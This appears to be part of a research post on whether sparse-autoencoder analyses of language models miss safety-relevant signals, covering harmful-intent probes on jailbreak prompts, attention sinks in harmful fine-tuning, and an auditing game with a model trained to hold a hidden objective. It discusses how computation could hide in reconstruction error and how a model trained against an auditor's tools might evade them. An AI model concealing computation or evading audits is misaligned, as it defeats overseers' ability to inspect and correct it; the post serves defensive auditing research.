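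The component also seems to hold little information about Qwen's predictions. Delisle and Tan tried to predict the entropy of Qwen's output from different parts of the activation. The first principal component alone scored 0.04, while the rest of the activation scored 0.68.

### Probes for harmful intent

Smith and colleagues provide stronger evidence that SAEs can lose safety-relevant information. They studied whether SAE latents could help detect harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains.

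The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on prompts of the same kind and on 3,850 prompts of new kinds, with different sources, jailbreaks and harmless disguises. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
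| Loss from using Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after fine-tuning the SAE on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new kinds of prompt, the probe put about 1 pair in 1,000 in the wrong order when it used raw activations, and about 49 in 1,000 when it used Gemma Scope's reconstructions. On familiar prompts, the difference was so small that an ordinary test would probably have missed the problem.

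A probe using the best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they generalised less well than the raw-activation probe, the opposite of what the team expected. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed only about half of the gap.

Marks, who worked on a 2025 auditing game, objected that these sparse probes don't test whether an SAE is complete. Even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better, because harmful intent may not depend on a small number of concepts. This is a good objection to the experiments with a few latents, but it doesn't explain the loss from the full reconstruction, where the probe could use everything the SAE kept.

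There is another possible explanation for that loss. The reconstruction may have kept the signal but changed its direction on new prompts, so that a probe trained on familiar ones no longer fitted. Splitting the raw-activation probe's score would help to settle this. If the probe has weights $w$, then

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\hat x+w\cdot e$$

Suppose the probe's average score on new prompts is 8 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and the reconstruction accounts for 4 of those points. Then half of the signal the probe relies on is in the error.

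The results support the information and exclusion conditions but don't test the use condition. The labels reflect human judgements of harm, and the model's refusals may depend on something slightly different. A commenter in the same discussion as Marks suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would come closer to testing use, but a good prediction still wouldn't show that the model uses the same signal.

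Other studies had similar results. Smith and colleagues cite a comparison across many datasets in which sparse SAE probes rarely performed best, and a study by Apollo Research in which raw-activation probes were better at detecting deception. They also cite one exception, a study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes did slightly better. After these results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority.

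### Attention sinks and harmful fine-tuning

When the attention sink is a fixed BOS token, its vector can't depend on the text, but the amount of attention it receives can vary with it. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) links this attention to harmful fine-tuning, in which further training on data with harmful answers undoes a model's refusals.

They measure the average attention that other tokens in a text give to its main sink token, and call this the head's sink value $\alpha_h$. They then compare harmful prompts followed by harmful answers with harmful prompts followed by refusals:

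$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful answers})-\alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

This *sink divergence* was positive in about half of the heads. The researchers fine-tuned a model using Lisa, an existing defence, and varied the share of harmful examples. As that share rose from 0 to 0.5, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580. The model also gave more harmful answers, with its harmful score rising from 14.8% at a share of 0.1 to 20.1% at 0.4.

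A change of 27 heads is small. If the counts come from Llama 3 8B, one of the three models in the study, that is less than 3% of its 1,024 heads. More harmful data could also cause both changes without one causing the other.

Liu and colleagues disabled heads from each group to test for a causal link, but their description of the result is contradictory. The heading and figure caption indicate that disabling heads with positive divergence makes the model less harmful, while a sentence in the same passage states that it makes the model more harmful.

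The version in that sentence may not be a slip, since it makes sense if sinks let heads do nothing. A head with positive divergence gives more attention to the sink during harmful answers than during refusals, so it would contribute more to the refusals, and disabling it might weaken them. But disabling a head also removes everything else it does, so even a consistent result wouldn't show that the sink itself matters.

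The defence they propose adds a penalty on positive divergence to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\max(d_h,\,0)$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This defence lowered the harmful score by averages of 5.5 to 11.4 points compared with six other defences, while keeping similar accuracy on the customer's task. This result is better evidence than the head counts that sinks and harmfulness are connected.

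The penalty also makes sink divergence a poor way to audit the resulting model, because training has directly reduced it. Liu and colleagues sensibly judge the model by its answers instead. The amount of attention a sink receives is easy to measure. But an analyst who relied only on attribution graphs, which freeze the attention weights, wouldn't learn why those weights differ between harmful answers and refusals.

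### How the components compare

| Component | Information | Use | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed BOS token | None about later text, because of causal masking | Llama 3.1 8B needs its large activation, but only as a constant | Lieberum and colleagues train and test SAEs without it |
| Attention to the sink | Liu and colleagues found differences between harmful answers and refusals | Likely in general, but the test on harmful behaviour is unclear | Attribution graphs freeze it |
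| Later sinks and chat markers | Smith and colleagues could read harmful intent at the end of the user's turn | Qwen needs a component that varies with the text, but nobody has linked it to harmful intent | Happens when analysts drop special tokens or long vectors |
| Register tokens | Jiang and colleagues could read an image's class from one | Much of the effect is nearly constant | Models discard them at the output |
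| Dense latents | Sun and colleagues found position and entropy signals, among others | Changing some of them alters the entropy or subject of the output | Training penalties and unweighted averages |
| Dead latents | None while inactive, though some may respond to rare inputs | None while inactive | Analysts prune them |
| Reconstruction error | Probably part of the signal for harmful intent | Engels and colleagues found that each part affects predictions roughly in proportion to its size | It has no labelled units |

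The reconstruction error is the strongest candidate for hiding computation. The grammar study on Gemma 2 2B exchanged errors between sentences, much like the swap test, and the result suggests that the error can hold specific information that the model uses. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) also found, in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, that behaviour suppressed through SAE latents can persist in the unexplained remainder, which is a warning for safety work.

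Dense latents are less concerning because an analyst can at least see when they are active. They become more concerning if a penalty or a separate linear path removes them from the SAE. For example, the linear path that Deng and colleagues added may have absorbed topic information, so an analyst who ignored it could miss what a text is about.

These findings are examples of omission. Smith et al., Engels et al. and Deng et al. all studied publicly available models, using SAEs trained on them afterwards. They weren't testing for concealment, so their results don't show whether any model has learned to conceal computation in catch-all components without being made to.

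### What raw-activation probes can and can't find

The same experiments also give a reason not to be alarmed. A probe on raw activations receives both the reconstruction and the error, so it can use the signal whichever part holds it. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, such probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompt. The SAE lost some information about harm, but that information was still easy to find in the raw activations. The researchers expect these probes to be useful as monitors that need little compute.

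A probe needs labelled examples, though, so someone has to know what to look for. SAEs don't have this limitation, and Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data, which also kept the raw-activation probes from learning the same shortcut.

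Even this advantage may be modest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could also identify such misleading patterns.

Together, probes and SAEs cover most cases. A probe can find a property that people have labelled, even if the SAE misses it, and an SAE can reveal a property nobody thought to label if it has suitable latents. Neither finds an unlabelled property that the SAE misses.

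Labels can be hard to get even for a property that people have thought of. Marks gives the example of a model that outputs either its best estimate of the correct answer or its prediction of what people will think is correct. These match whenever people are right, so ordinary data can't easily distinguish them. One reply questioned whether this would be a problem in practice if researchers worked hard enough to collect better data. If it is a problem, and the relevant signal is in the reconstruction error, neither an ordinary probe nor the SAE's latents would reveal it.

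### A model with a planted objective

In the auditing game, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged auditors to find it. SAEs contributed to the successful audits. Enough of the relevant information about that model was in places the auditors looked, so an SAE with a substantial error can still help expose a hidden objective.

It is less clear how much credit the SAEs deserve. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the same game, and concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability methods than the team had realised. This weakens the case for SAEs but helps auditing, because if the model learned its objective from training data, someone with access to that data may find the objective there, wherever the model represents it.

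A planted objective is an imperfect test of concealment because the researchers knew what they had put into the model, and finding one objective doesn't show how often auditors would find others. A harder version of the game would train the model against the auditors' SAE, then give the auditors both that SAE and a new one. If the auditors succeeded only with the new SAE, training would have taught the model to evade the first.

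### Checking the omitted parts

An analyst should first list everything the analysis leaves out, including token positions, latents and errors, and give the exact cut-offs. They should then report each omitted part's share of the variance, both on all tokens and on the excluded tokens alone. If one direction dominates the activations, they should also report the error outside that direction.

A small error doesn't prove that the analysis is complete. In a synthetic test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also criticises judging SAEs by reconstruction error and next-token loss instead of by how well they perform on useful tasks.

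The analyst can then measure how much each part $c$ affects the behaviour of interest:

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{m(\text{intact})-m(c\text{ replaced})}{m(\text{intact})-m(\text{all parts replaced})}$$

The shares may not add up to one, because parts can interact or duplicate one another. Here $m$ should measure the behaviour itself, because average loss can hide a large effect on rare tokens. Suppose replacing the error adds 5 nats to the loss on the one token in 10,000 where a model decides to deceive. The average loss then rises by only 0.0005 nats.

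The choice of replacement also affects the results. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by the effect of replacing their values with random draws, only 4% of the top 50 matched between training runs. When they changed values only on tokens where the latent was already active, 83% matched. Analysts should therefore state which replacement they used and compare its effect with that of replacing a random part of the same size.

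To check for known concerns, researchers should train separate probes on the raw activation, the reconstruction and the error, and test them on prompts unlike the training data. If a probe finds a signal in an omitted part, the swap test can show whether the model uses that signal, but zeroing the part can't.

Analysts need to repeat all of these steps on rare inputs. A random sample will usually miss such inputs, as it does rarely active latents, so analysts have to construct some, such as new jailbreaks, scrambled spelling or unusual languages. They should report the worst cases alongside the average. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the loss from using reconstructions was about 27 times as large on new kinds of prompt as on familiar ones. A developer's system card, which describes a model's safety tests, could include the same comparison for every behaviour the developer audited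 with an SAE.
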